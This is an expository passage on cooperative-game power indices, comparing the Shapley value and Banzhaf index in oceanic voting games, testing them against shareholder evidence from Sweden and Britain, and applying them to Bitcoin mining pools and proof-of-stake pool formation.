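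The loss from uniting also occurs with finitely many players. In a table of glove-market values in Shapley's 1967 paper, each of four holders of right gloves facing eight holders of left gloves has a value of 0.802. If the four unite, they are equally likely to arrive after any number of left gloves from 0 to 8, so their average contribution is $26/9$ dollars, or 0.722 each.

The value assigns the abundant side a positive payoff because that side could make itself scarce. In Shapley's example, a market has one more right glove than left gloves. Competition would drive the price of right gloves to zero, but if two holders of right gloves withdrew, left gloves would be in excess. Withdrawing would waste a pair, but Shapley thought the threat alone might raise the price. The core does not reflect this threat, since a group that withdraws its gloves cannot earn anything with them on its own.

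## The Banzhaf index and the evidence from company shareholders

The main alternative to the Shapley value is the core in markets and the Banzhaf index in voting. For a company with one large shareholder, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index differ greatly. A 30% holder facing an ocean of small shareholders has a Shapley value of 0.43 and a Banzhaf index of 1. Researchers have tested these measures against the prices of shares with different voting rights and against expert judgements about who controls a company.

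### Counting coalitions instead of orders

John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, proposed his index in 1965. For a player $i$, one goes through all coalitions of the other players and counts those that lose without $i$ and win with $i$. Each is a swing. If $\eta_i$ is the number of swings, the index is

$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{2^{\,n-1}},$$

which is the probability that $i$ decides the vote when every other voter tosses a fair coin. These probabilities need not add up to 1. Many users therefore divide each one by their sum, and the result is the normalised Banzhaf index.

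In the game $[6; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]$, the large player has a swing when three, four or five of the seven single voters are in favour. That happens in $35 + 35 + 21 = 91$ of the 128 coalitions, so its index is 0.711. A single voter has 21 swings and an index of 0.164. The eight indices add up to 1.86, and dividing each by this sum gives 0.382 for the large player and 0.088 for each single voter. The Shapley values, 0.375 and 0.089, are almost the same.

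This agreement disappears as the small voters become more numerous. If each of the seven splits into ten, and a motion still needs more than half of the votes, the large player's Shapley value rises only to 0.423, but its normalised Banzhaf index rises to 0.99. The large player decides the outcome whenever between 21 and 50 of the 70 small voters are in favour, and if they vote by coin toss, the number in favour almost always falls in that range.

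### An ocean that always splits in half

The limit follows from the same observation. Let the small voters have total weight $\alpha$. If each tosses a coin, the weight in favour has mean $\alpha/2$, and its variance vanishes as the voters become smaller. In the limit the ocean always contributes exactly $\alpha/2$ to each side. If $S$ is the set of other major players in favour, player $i$ is decisive when

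$$w(S) + \frac{\alpha}{2} < q \le w(S) + w_i + \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

Subtracting $\alpha/2$ throughout leaves the condition for a swing in a finite game among the major players alone,

$$\left[\,q - \frac{\alpha}{2};\; w_1, \dots, w_m\right].$$

Dubey and Shapley (1979) established this result in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*. It holds except at certain quotas where the inequality is exactly balanced. Weber (1979) extended it to a family of measures in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*. If every voter is in favour with probability $t$, the ocean contributes $t\alpha$ and the major players face a quota of $q - t\alpha$. The Banzhaf index fixes $t$ at one half, while the Shapley value averages over all $t$ from 0 to 1.

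At a quota of one half, $q - \alpha/2$ is exactly half of the major players' combined weight. In effect, the major players decide by majority vote among themselves, as if the small shareholders had not voted. A lone major player always wins that vote, so it has all the power whether it holds 30% of the votes or 1%.

At other quotas, a lone major player of weight $w$ has all the power if

$$\frac{1-w}{2} < q < \frac{1+w}{2}$$

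and none if $q$ lies outside this range. A 30% holder is all-powerful at any quota between 35 and 65%. A 1% holder is all-powerful between 49.5 and 50.5%, and at a quota of 51% it has no power at all. The range has length $w$, so the average over all quotas equals the player's weight, just as it does for the Shapley value. But the Shapley value is the same at 50 and 51%, which Rydqvist considered more realistic.

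The claim about the 30% holder is much safer than the claim about the 1% holder. It requires only that between 29 and 71% of the small shareholders' votes go in favour. The claim about the 1% holder requires between about 49.5 and 50.5%, which depends on the small shareholders voting independently. Gelman and colleagues' evidence that votes do not behave like independent coin tosses therefore counts heavily against the claim about the 1% holder and much less against the other.

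With two major players and a quota of one half, the larger one has all the power under the Banzhaf index, however small its lead. If they hold 40.1% and 39.9% of the votes and the ocean holds the other 20%, their Banzhaf indices are 1 and 0, while their Shapley values are both close to 0.25.

### Pitfall quotas

If the two holders have exactly 40% each, the normalised Banzhaf index gives all the power to the ocean. Dubey and Shapley found that such "pitfall" points occur whenever some set of major players plus half of the ocean exactly meets the quota. Rydqvist illustrates them with the game $[0.6;\, 0.4+\varepsilon,\, 0.2;\, 0.4-\varepsilon]$, in which the major players' own quota is $0.4 + \varepsilon/2$.

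If $\varepsilon$ is positive, player 1 reaches that quota alone and has all the power. If $\varepsilon$ is negative, player 1 falls just short and needs player 2, so each has half the power. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the two major players have no power. The table gives the limits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $0$ and $-0.01$, with the Shapley values for comparison.

| Votes in % (player 1 / player 2 / ocean) | Normalised Banzhaf index | Shapley value |
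|---|---|---|
| 41 / 20 / 39 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.631 / 0.119 / 0.250 |
| 40 / 20 / 40 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.625 / 0.125 / 0.250 |
| 39 / 20 / 41 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 0.595 / 0.131 / 0.274 |

The middle row comes from adding up many small probabilities. When player 1 is in favour and player 2 against, which happens a quarter of the time, the proposal needs exactly half of the ocean. With $k$ small voters, each then has a chance of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi k)}$ of being decisive. The small voters' indices therefore add up to about $\tfrac14\sqrt{2k/\pi}$, which is 20 for 10,000 voters. The major players' indices before normalisation are 0.75 and 0.25. Normalising divides them by a sum that grows without limit as $k$ increases, so they tend to zero.

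In a finite electorate, a pitfall covers a range of weights. With 10,000 small voters, player 1 has to gain or lose about two percentage points before the ocean's share of the index nearly disappears.

Weber objected that, near such a point, a major player can gain power by giving up votes. In the table, player 1's normalised index rises from 0 to 0.5 when its holding falls from 40% to 39%. He blamed the normalisation, which adds probabilities that each player calculates from its own standpoint, and called this "a probabilistic analogue of adding apples and oranges". The Shapley value is the only member of his family of measures whose values always add up to 1, and he concluded that no other measure should be used for weighted voting.

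The Banzhaf index can be used without normalisation. Player 1's index is then 1, 0.75 and 0.5 in the three rows, so it at least falls as the player loses votes. The jumps remain because they come from the assumption that the ocean always splits exactly in half.

### Coleman's case against the Shapley value

The sociologist James Coleman criticised the Shapley value. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968) analysed the power that voting rules give people. He thought that knowing this power helps to predict behaviour but is not enough on its own. Leech summarises two objections from the 1971 version of this work.

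The first concerns orders of arrival. Coleman saw little reason to represent a vote as an order of players, since doing so gives coalitions of different sizes different weights. It is unclear why size should matter if the question is whether one more vote would make a coalition win. Under this representation, a particular coalition of $t$ other players has weight $t!\,(n-t-1)!/n!$. In the game with eight players, this is $1/8$ for the empty coalition and $1/280$ for any coalition of three, whereas the Banzhaf index gives every coalition weight $1/128$.

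There are 35 coalitions of three, however, so together they also have weight $1/8$. The Shapley value treats all coalition sizes as equally likely, whereas the Banzhaf index treats all coalitions as equally likely, so that three or four of the seven others are in favour more than half of the time. Neither measure requires an order of arrival. Letting voters share an unknown probability of support gives the Shapley value, and fixing that probability at one half gives the Banzhaf index. The objection then becomes a factual question about how much support varies from one vote to the next.

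Coleman's second objection was that a winning coalition usually has nothing to divide. The Shapley value was designed for games in which the members share what they win. In a voting game, a worth of 1 only means that the coalition wins, but the theory treats it as a quantity that is the same in every vote. Coleman argued that a decision normally "carries its own consequences", which the winners can't redistribute among themselves. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover later distinguished power as a share of a prize, which they associated with the Shapley–Shubik index, from power as influence over a decision, which they associated with the Banzhaf index.

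The Shapley–Shubik index can also describe influence, because the probability of being decisive can be defined without a prize. In a company there may well be a prize, since an investor who wants control can pay for votes, and those who sell receive part of the value of control. Leech excluded this possibility by assuming that good corporate governance prevents large shareholders from enriching themselves at the others' expense. But share prices should reflect any prize that buyers expect.

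### What investors in Stockholm paid for a vote

Many Swedish companies have two classes of shares that differ mainly in their votes. An A-share typically has one vote and a B-share a tenth of a vote. Rydqvist compared the prices of the two classes in about 20 companies a year from 1975 to 1983, and about 40 in 1984 and 1985.

The raw difference in price depends on how many A-shares there are, because a vote is a larger fraction of the total when few shares have full votes. He therefore calculated what percentage of the share price would be due to the vote if all shares had equal votes. If $a$ is the proportion of A-shares, $\gamma$ the number of votes of a B-share relative to an A-share, and $P_A$ and $P_B$ the prices, this voting premium is

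$$\frac{a + \gamma(1-a)}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{P_A - P_B}{aP_A + (1-a)P_B}.$$

Suppose a fifth of the shares are A-shares, a B-share has a tenth of a vote, and an A-share costs 110 kronor and a B-share 100. The A-share costs 10% more, but the voting premium is only 3.1%.

Rydqvist assumed that everyday trading takes place among small shareholders. On this assumption, the theory predicts that the voting premium rises with the ocean's power ratio. The premium should be zero where one holder has a majority and highest where two large rivals are evenly matched.

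Calculating the ratio required deciding which shareholders vote together, especially when companies own shares in one another. For example, suppose an investor has 25% of the votes in company A and 25% in company B. A holds another 25% of the votes in B, and small shareholders hold the rest in both companies. The investor's value in A is $\tfrac13$, which Rydqvist used as the probability that the investor also decides how A votes in B. If the investor does, it controls half of the votes in B and has a value of 1. Otherwise, its value is $\tfrac14$. Its overall value in B is therefore $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$.

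He then ran a regression for each year, controlling for company size and foreign demand for the B-shares. The table gives the estimated increase in the voting premium, in percentage points, when the ocean's power ratio rises by 1. The t-values are in brackets, and a value of about 2 or more usually counts as significant. The last column repeats the test, treating the two largest holders as one in companies where this might be realistic and would change the ratio.

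| Year | Companies | Main estimate | Two largest holders combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 21 | 0.4 (0.4) | −0.5 (−0.4) |
| 1983 | 24 | 4.4 (3.0) | 1.3 (0.7) |
| 1984 | 39 | 3.2 (2.0) | 6.5 (2.6) |
| 1985 | 41 | 8.0 (2.8) | 6.6 (2.2) |

The estimates for 1983 to 1985 support the prediction, though the 1983 estimate depends on which shareholders count as a group. From 1975 to 1981 every estimate was negative. In 1978 and 1979 the t-values were −2.7 and −2.1, so votes tended to be cheaper where the theory predicted they would be more expensive.

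Rydqvist attributed the change to the death of the industrialist Marcus Wallenberg in September 1982. Wallenberg had held controlling blocks in companies that made up about 40% of the stock exchange's value, and about 20 new competitors for control appeared after he died. The proportion of companies in which large holders bought heavily rose from 3 or 4% in most years of the late 1970s to 30% in 1985. If nobody competes for control, small holders have no one to sell their votes to, so the votes have no price. This explanation is plausible and fits Manne's hypothesis about takeovers, but it means the theory predicts prices only under conditions that held in three of the eleven years.

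The fit was loose even in those years. A zero ratio should mean no premium, but the estimated constants were 3.9, 5.4 and 5.9 percentage points. Some companies with a majority owner also had high premiums. One was Bulten-Kanthal, which was fighting Höganäs while each bought shares in the other.

In four struggles for control, at Custos, MoDo, Sandvik and Swedish Match, the voting premium rose while someone was buying up votes and fell sharply when the struggle ended. Rydqvist concluded that the price of a vote largely reflected what one more vote was worth to a major shareholder, which can be well above the ocean's power ratio. He therefore warned against reading his estimates as the strategic value of a small shareholder's vote.

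He also examined 22 sales of large blocks, averaging 32% of the votes. The buyers paid 10.3% more than the price of small lots, after adjustment for voting rights. The premium rose by 6.0 percentage points (t = 2.5) for each unit by which the block's power ratio exceeded the ocean's, although this difference explained only about a fifth of the variation. The constant was again well above zero, at 6.7 points.

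He also used a statistical model to test whether the ocean's ratio predicts changes in ownership, allowing for company size, recent changes and the busier years from 1983. The ratio's coefficient was 1.7 (t = 6.4), so the odds of a change rise about fivefold when the ratio rises by 1. Much of this result came from the contrast between companies with and without a majority owner, which one can see without calculating Shapley values.

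None of these tests compared the Shapley value with the Banzhaf index. At a quota of one half, the limiting form of the Banzhaf index gives the ocean no power in any company with a large shareholder, except at a pitfall. It therefore can't explain why small lots of votes cost more in some of these companies than in others. The Swedish prices are evidence that small shareholders' votes matter when no one has a majority and control is contested, but they are much weaker evidence for the exact numbers in the oceanic formulas.

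### Who controls British companies

Leech tested both indices against judgements about control. His data covered 444 large British companies without a majority shareholder, and listed every holding above 0.25% of the votes in 1985 or 1986. The median company had 27 such holdings, which together carried 66% of the votes.

The remaining shareholders were unknown, so he calculated each index under two extreme assumptions. In the concentrated case, the unknown holdings are as large as the data allow, at 0.25% each. In the dispersed case, they form an ocean.

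The standard of comparison came from studies of corporate control. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means examined large American corporations in the 1920s, using contested votes, press reports and the knowledge of people on Wall Street. They concluded that a holding of about 20% was usually enough for "working control", meaning that the owner could attract enough support from scattered shareholders to win. The London Stock Exchange's listing rules defined a controlling shareholder as one with 30% or more. Leech therefore required the largest holder's index to be close to 1 almost always when the holding was above 30% of the votes, often between 20 and 30%, sometimes between 15 and 20%, and almost never below 15%. The index should also depend on the size of the second-largest holding.

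Sun Life and Liberty illustrate the difference. In both companies the largest shareholder had between 22% and 23% of the votes. The second-largest had only 3.5% in Sun Life, but in Liberty it had almost as many votes as the largest.

| Company | Two largest holdings (%) | Largest holder's Shapley value | Largest holder's Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2 and 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
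| Liberty | 22.63 and 22.57 | 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.23 |

The two Banzhaf figures are for the concentrated and dispersed cases, and the indices are normalised. The Banzhaf index distinguishes a shareholder whose rivals are all small from one who has a rival of equal size, but the Shapley value hardly does.

In the sample, the largest shareholder's Shapley value never exceeded 0.42 when that shareholder had 20 to 30% of the votes, or 0.61 when it had 30 to 40%. Among the 19 companies whose largest shareholder had over 40%, the Shapley value exceeded 0.9 in only three or four, while the Banzhaf index exceeded 0.95 in 18. Leech concluded that the Shapley–Shubik index should be rejected as an empirical measure and that there was no reason to reject the Banzhaf index.

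His own figures are less favourable to the Banzhaf index than this verdict suggests. Of the 30 companies whose largest holder had between 30 and 40%, the index exceeded 0.95 in 11 under the concentrated assumption and 14 under the dispersed one, which is hardly "almost always". Of the 85 companies whose largest holder had between 20 and 30%, it did so in at most 10. The Banzhaf index came closer to the criteria than the Shapley value did, but it did not really meet them. Some of the shortfall is sensible, since a large second holder can prevent control.

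The Banzhaf index also depends heavily on shareholders nobody can observe. The largest holder of Berisford, a food and commodities company, had 5.8% of the votes. Its Banzhaf index was 0.08 in the concentrated case and 0.53 in the dispersed case, and it is 1 if all the other shareholders are treated as part of the ocean. The Shapley value was 0.06 in both of Leech's cases and would also be 0.06 in the third.

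The two indices can agree when no voter is large. In the concentrated case, the largest shareholder in Plessey had 1.9% of the votes and scored 0.020 on both indices. *Power indices in large voting bodies* derives a general condition under which both indices become proportional to votes in the limit.

The criteria themselves are open to question. Expert opinion about control starts largely from the size of the holding, so a test based on it partly measures whether an index agrees with a rule of thumb. Experts also judge companies in which many shareholders never vote, but the indices are calculated as if everyone does.

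### Small shareholders who stay away

When only a fraction $\tau$ of the ocean votes, a lone major player's Shapley value rises by a factor of $1/\tau$, up to a maximum of 1. If half of the ocean votes, a 30% holder's value doubles from 0.43 to 0.86. The value reaches 0.9 for a 30% holder if turnout among small shareholders is 48% or less, and for a 20% holder if it is 28% or less. The Shapley value therefore comes close to the experts' thresholds at low but possible turnouts.

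The correction also separates Leech's two companies. The table treats every shareholder except the largest in Sun Life, and except the two largest in Liberty, as part of the ocean.

| Turnout in the ocean | Sun Life, largest holder | Liberty, largest holder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.25 |

When small shareholders abstain, a large holder with no rival gains power, but one with an equal rival gains little because the rival's share of the votes cast grows too. Much of what Leech counted against the Shapley value may therefore result from assuming full turnout. The Banzhaf limit at a quota of one half needs no correction for abstention, because the major players are in the same position whether the ocean of small shareholders splits evenly or abstains.

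Berg, Mæland and colleagues (1993), in *Politics, Economics and the Measurement of Power*, calculated Shapley–Shubik indices for six Swedish companies with and without the ocean. Leaving it out raised the power of the major owners. In three of the companies, a single group with only about 25% of the votes then controlled almost every decision. Berg and colleagues preferred the figures without the ocean because so few small shareholders attend meetings, though they noted that some of them sometimes attend and act as a group.

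The right $\tau$ is therefore hard to choose. Attendance at a routine meeting may be a poor guide to turnout in a contested vote, when shareholders have more reason to take part and rivals have more reason to seek their support. Under Manne's hypothesis, even shareholders who never attend matter.

### What prices and judgements of control measure

The price of a vote depends on what control is worth, how likely a struggle for control is, and how much the vote would matter in that struggle. A low price can mean that the vote is powerless, that no one expects a struggle, or that control brings little profit. Judging who controls a company means judging who normally gets their way, taking into account abstention, alliances and managers' willingness to listen to a large shareholder before any vote.

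The two can differ within one company. A holder of 22% may dominate poorly attended meetings while the small shareholders' votes still command a premium, because a challenger could buy a majority from them. The Swedish and British findings are therefore compatible. A Shapley value with full turnout is better suited to analysing a possible contest in which every vote is for sale, while a Banzhaf index or a Shapley value corrected for turnout is better suited to analysing who usually prevails.

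The choice matters in research on common ownership, where investors hold shares in several competing companies. Economists want to know whether these companies compete less fiercely to protect their shareholders' other investments. *Corporate control under common ownership* (Vravosinos, 2025) examines the standard model, in which a manager maximises a weighted average of the shareholders' total profits from all their holdings. Most researchers set the weights, which represent control, equal to shareholdings, but some use normalised Banzhaf indices.

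In this model, a group of shareholders with the same interests generally loses all influence as its shares are spread among more and more people. Versions of the model that avoid this give large shareholders no control when very small ones are also present. Replacing the weights with oceanic Shapley values would not help, because each shareholder's interests count in proportion to its weight multiplied by its stake. For a 30% holder, that product is $0.429 \times 0.3$, or 0.129. For 700 small shareholders with the other 70%, the products add up to only 0.0006, although together they have more than half the power.

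Vravosinos instead models the company's decisions as a bargain in which a shareholder's influence also depends on what it would lose if the shareholders failed to agree. In this model, large and very small shareholders can have power at the same time, and their power can change with conditions outside the company, such as its competitors' strategies. Neither the Shapley value nor the Banzhaf index takes these outside conditions into account.

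## Computing power and stake in blockchains

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep without a central authority. The network repeatedly picks one participant to add the next block of transactions and collect a reward, and a participant's chance of being picked is proportional to its share of some costly resource. Under proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, the resource is computing power. Participants called miners race to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the block. Under proof of stake, participants lock up coins of the network's own currency, and someone with 1% of the locked coins adds about 1% of the blocks. A small participant's income is very irregular. Bitcoin gains a block about every ten minutes, so a miner with a hundred-thousandth of the computing power would find one about every two years. Most miners therefore join pools, which combine their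 computing power and divide the rewards, giving each member a small but steady income.

### Pools in place of shareholders

Leonardos and colleagues applied the oceanic model to blockchains in 2019. Computing power or stake takes the place of votes, pools are the major players, and solo miners form the ocean. The quota is half of the total resources, because whoever controls a majority can decide what goes into the record.

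They looked at the blocks found in Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest cryptocurrencies, as of March 2019. The ten largest pools had found 81% of Bitcoin's blocks, led by BTC.com with 18.2%, and 88% of Ethereum's, led by Ethermine with 28.2%. Larger pools had higher power ratios in both networks, apart from one small exception in Ethereum. They showed the ratios only in a chart, but a simpler calculation indicates their size. If Ethereum's five largest pools are the major players and all others form the ocean, Ethermine's ratio is 1.20 and the ocean's is 0.80.

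They also simulated how pools might form. In the first simulation, which they call crystallisation, all resources start in the ocean and a single pool grows out of it.

| Pool's share of resources | Pool's power ratio | Ratio of the remaining ocean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 0.82 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 0.56 |

The pool's ratio is always the higher one, and Leonardos and colleagues concluded that miners have a motive to merge even in a perfectly decentralised network. The gap between the two columns overstates that motive, though. Every miner had a ratio of 1 before the merger, so the members of a 40% pool gain 0.67 per unit of resources. The rest of the gap is the loss to miners outside the pool.

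In the second simulation, newcomers bring additional resources and choose between entering as a pool and mining alone. The existing network has two pools with 6 and 4 units of resources and an ocean with 90. Ten new units are worth 0.099 as a pool and 0.090 in the ocean, so the newcomers do better together. If the existing pools have 55 and 5 units instead, ten new units are worth 0.0446 as a pool and 0.0455 in the ocean, so the newcomers do slightly better mining alone. The larger pool then has 37% of the original resources, above the one-third threshold at which small blocks stop being profitable.

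Which simulation applies depends on the type of network. Anyone can add computing power to Bitcoin by buying more machines, so a newcomer to proof of work resembles the entrant with new votes. Under proof of stake, a new large player has to take coins out of the ocean, since most coins have to come from their present owners. Leonardos and colleagues point out that this can make entry harder. The difference also affects security, since the cost of acquiring a majority of computing power does not depend directly on the price of the currency. They cited an estimate of 1.5 billion dollars for that cost for Bitcoin and Ethereum in 2019.

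### Bitcoin's pools in 2026

Ethereum moved from mining to staking in 2022, but Bitcoin still uses proof of work. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* lists who found each of the 1,008 blocks in a week ending in early October 2026. In the table, the five pools with more than 5% of the blocks count as major players, and everyone else is the ocean. The major players together have 81% of the blocks, so the values come from the general integral formula.

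| Pool | Share of blocks | Value | Power ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry USA | 26.6% | 0.316 | 1.19 |
| AntPool | 21.0% | 0.232 | 1.10 |
| F2Pool | 16.4% | 0.167 | 1.02 |
| ViaBTC | 9.8% | 0.072 | 0.73 |
| SpiderPool | 7.0% | 0.061 | 0.86 |
| All others | 19.1% | 0.153 | 0.80 |

The pattern is much the same as in 2019. The three largest pools have more power than their share of the blocks, and the others have less.

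The weak part of this calculation is the ocean, which consists almost entirely of smaller pools. The largest of them, SecPool, makes up over a fifth of it. Only 1.4% of the blocks came from miners whom Hashrate Index could not identify. Nearly all of Bitcoin's small miners are inside pools, so a game between pools has perhaps a dozen players and hardly any ocean. The values also depend on which pools are treated as major players. With only Foundry and AntPool, the interior formula gives them 0.304 and 0.198, so AntPool's value changes by 0.034.

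The weights change quickly. In a similar table from mid-May 2026, Hashrate Index gave Foundry 31.6% of the blocks and AntPool 15.3%. By the same method, Foundry's value was 0.406 in May, so it has fallen by 0.09 in less than five months, while AntPool's has risen from 0.138 to 0.232. Part of this may be luck, because a pool with a quarter of the computing power finds a quarter of the blocks only on average, and over 1,000 blocks the standard error of its share is about 1.4 percentage points.

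Mining pools usually tag the blocks they find. b10c's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* explains that analysts identify pools from these tags and from the addresses that receive the rewards. The tags and addresses may not show whether two pools have an arrangement with each other, which would make them a single player in the game.

### A game of choosing pools

Kiayias and colleagues study which pools coin owners would form under proof of stake, with a few large owners and a continuum of small ones. These small owners are much closer to the players the oceanic model was designed for. Each pool is a separate oceanic game, and its members divide money according to the Shapley value.

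Every player either opens a pool or joins someone else's. A pool earns 1 if its members' total stake reaches a threshold $h$, and 0 otherwise. Stake beyond $h$ earns nothing extra. The threshold represents rules like Ethereum's, under which an owner needs 32 coins to register as a validator, the equivalent of a miner. No large player has a stake of $h$ or more, because such a player could run pools alone.

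Coleman's objection that the winners have nothing to divide has no force here, since the pool's reward is a sum of money.

Take a pool with one large player of stake $a$ and a mass $k$ of small players, where $a + k \ge h$. As in a vote with one major player, the large player's share of the reward is the length of the window of arrival times in which it is pivotal:

$$\frac{k+a-h}{k} \quad\text{if } k \le h, \qquad\qquad \frac{a}{k} \quad\text{if } k > h.$$

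In the first case, the end of the queue cuts the window short. The small players divide the rest of the reward in proportion to their stakes.

Under this rule, the large player gets nothing from a pool with exactly the required stake, $a + k = h$, as in a vote that requires unanimity. A large player will therefore join only pools with more than the required stake, which limits how many pools can form.

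Kiayias and colleagues illustrate this with $h = 3$ and large players who each have a stake of $a = 2$. Suppose each large player shares a pool with a mass 2 of small players, and the remaining small players form pools of mass 4. Every pool then has a total stake of 4. A large player receives

$$\frac{2+2-3}{2} = \frac12 ,$$

and the small players in its pool share the other half, which is $\tfrac14$ per unit of stake. In the pools without a large player, a mass of 4 shares a reward of 1, also $\tfrac14$ per unit.

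Nobody gains by moving alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A small player earns $\tfrac14$ per unit in every pool. A large player who moved to a pool of small players with total mass 4 would receive $a/k = \tfrac24$, the same as before. A large player who joined another large player would do worse, because the two would share a pool with a mass 2 of small players and each would be pivotal with probability only $\tfrac14$.

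### The price of stability

Blockchain designers generally want many independent pools. In the example each pool has a stake of 4 although 3 would be enough, so there are fewer pools than there could be. The price of stability measures this loss:

$$\text{price of stability} = \frac{\text{largest possible number of winning pools}}{\text{number of winning pools in the best equilibrium}} .$$

A price of 1 means that some equilibrium has as many pools as possible. With one large player and a very large ocean, the price in the example is $4/3$.

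No better equilibrium exists for these numbers. Suppose the large player shares its pool with a mass $k$ of small players, and each other pool consists of a mass $l$ of small players. Small players must earn the same per unit in both kinds of pool, which with $h-a = 1$ requires $1/k^2 = 1/l$, or $l = k^2$. The large player must also have no incentive to leave, which requires $(k-1)/k \ge 2/l$. Substituting $l = k^2$ gives $k(k-1) \ge 2$, so $k \ge 2$ and $l \ge 4$.

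Kiayias and colleagues proved that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, Shapley sharing has a price of stability of at most $4/3 + \varepsilon$ if the ocean is large enough and every large player's stake lies between $h/4$ and $h$. The required size of the ocean depends on $\varepsilon$ and on the total stake of the large players. In the equilibria they construct, pools of small players have a stake of $\tfrac43 h$, and a large player receives at most 0.05 more than its share of the pool's stake.

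Without an ocean, the guarantee is weaker. In the atomic model, each small player has a stake of 1 and each large one has the same stake $a$, with $1 < a < h$. The price of stability is at most 2 if there are at least $(2h-1)^2 + n_b(h+1)$ small players, where $n_b$ is the number of large ones. For $h = 32$ and one large player, that is 4,002 small players. Nobody knows whether the price can reach 2 under this condition. The worst case found so far has $h = 4$ and $a = 2$, and its price is 1.5 because pools of small players have six members instead of four.

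In practice, most pools share rewards in proportion to stake after the operator takes a cut. Under this rule the price of stability is 1, whatever the stakes and with or without an ocean. In the example, pools of exactly 3 are stable under proportional sharing, since the large player receives $\tfrac23$ and would get only $\tfrac25$ by moving to a pool of small players.

The general proof starts with the most evenly balanced division among those with the largest possible number of winning pools. A large player would gain by moving only if its new pool, including its own stake, had a smaller total stake than its old pool. The old pool without the player would then still be larger than the new pool was before the player arrived. The move would therefore make the pools more even, which contradicts the choice of the most balanced division.

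These results describe the best equilibrium, but players may end up in a much worse one, such as the single pool containing everyone. Kiayias and colleagues call that outcome unrealistic and expect players to move towards the better equilibria, but they leave the question of how players would get there to future work. A pool with twice the required stake earns no more than one that just reaches it, so players have a strong reason to spread out. The results could change if rewards kept growing with stake.

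### Splitting a stake between pools

Blockchain users can act under several names. A large owner may therefore split its stake and join several pools as if it were several people, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack.

Under proportional sharing this can pay even in the equilibrium with the most pools. In the counterexample of Kiayias and colleagues, three large players have a stake of $h/2+1$ each and $h/2-1$ small players have a stake of 1 each. Take $h = 10$, so the large players have 6 each and there are four small players. The best division has two pools. Two large players form one with a stake of 12, and the third joins the small players in the other, with a stake of 10. Each player in the first pool receives $\tfrac12$. If one of them moves a single unit to the second pool, both pools have a stake of 11, and this player receives

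$$\frac{5}{11} + \frac{1}{11} = \frac{6}{11} .$$

The unit earned little in the first pool, which had stake to spare, but it receives full payment in the second. The paper shows that similar gains are possible with an ocean when the total stake is not a multiple of $h$.

With Shapley sharing, a large player never gains by splitting its stake between pools in the constructed equilibria. If it withdraws an amount $x$ from a pool with a mass $k \le h$ of small players, it loses $x/k$, as long as the pool still reaches the threshold. In a pool of small players with mass $l \ge h$, that amount earns $x/l$, which is at most $x/k$. In the example with $h = 3$ and $a = 2$, a large player that withdraws half of its stake loses its entire reward of $\tfrac12$ and gains $\tfrac14$ elsewhere. The proof also covers moves into pools with another large player.

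This protection applies only at those equilibria. Suppose $h = 10$ and two large players with 6 each have formed a pool. Both are indispensable and receive $\tfrac12$ each. Either can withdraw one unit and remain indispensable, since the pool still has 11. The withdrawn unit earns another 0.1 in a pool of small players with mass 10. Kiayias and colleagues show that no rule in a wide class makes splitting unprofitable in every situation. If a player's reward grows less than proportionally with its stake over some range, the player can gain by splitting its stake in some situations.

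They also tested two variants of proportional sharing. Sharing in proportion to the squares of the stakes discourages splitting, but the price of stability can be $(h-1)/2$ or more, so it has no upper limit. Sharing in proportion to the square roots keeps the price of stability at 2 when there are enough small players, but encourages splitting. Another argument for the Shapley value is that the most profitable split is hard to find under it, whereas a simple algorithm finds it under proportional sharing. That seems a weak defence, because an attacker needs only a profitable split, not the best one.

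### Mining is not a vote

The Shapley value fits the division of a pool's reward better than it fits power over a whole network. Foundry's value of 0.316 describes its position in a contest for majority control, which doesn't normally take place. Its income depends on its share of the computing power, since a pool with 26.6% of the power finds about 26.6% of the blocks. Miners have a simpler reason to pool, which is to get a steadier income, and this is enough to explain the concentration that Leonardos and colleagues wanted to understand. Steadier income attracts even the smallest miner, although very small groups would gain almost no power by merging.

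A dispute in 2026 showed that miners with a majority of computing power cannot impose their choice on everyone. Some Bitcoin developers introduced temporary rules, BIP 110, to limit the data that transactions can carry. Dashjr, who supports the rules, writes in *Draft BIP* that nearly all miners deliberately broke them when they took effect on 8 August, and regards the resulting blocks as invalid. The draft documents a separate version of Bitcoin with a different puzzle, for which the miners' specialised machines are useless. The dissenters could not make the miners comply, but the miners could not stop them from leaving, whereas in a voting game the winning coalition decides for everybody.

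Members can also leave a pool. Brooks (2026) reported in *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns* that Binance would close its pool in November and that its miners were likely to move to larger operators. A pool that tried to misuse a majority could lose it as members left. Until they leave, the operator has real power, because under the usual protocol it chooses the transactions in a block. According to Spark's *Bitcoin Hashrate Distribution*, a newer protocol lets individual miners choose them, but only two pools were using it in mid-2026. A pool therefore differs from a major player in the oceanic model, which has a fixed weight and full control over it.

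### Other thresholds, and the exclusion of rivals

Levels of control other than a simple majority can also be dangerous. In many proof-of-stake networks, validators with two thirds of the stake must approve a block. A group with more than one third can therefore halt the network, and a group with two thirds can rewrite the record. In *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus*, Motepalli and Jacobsen (2025) calculated validators' Shapley values at both thresholds for ten such networks. The values were almost the same at each threshold, and their correlation with stake was about 0.9988.

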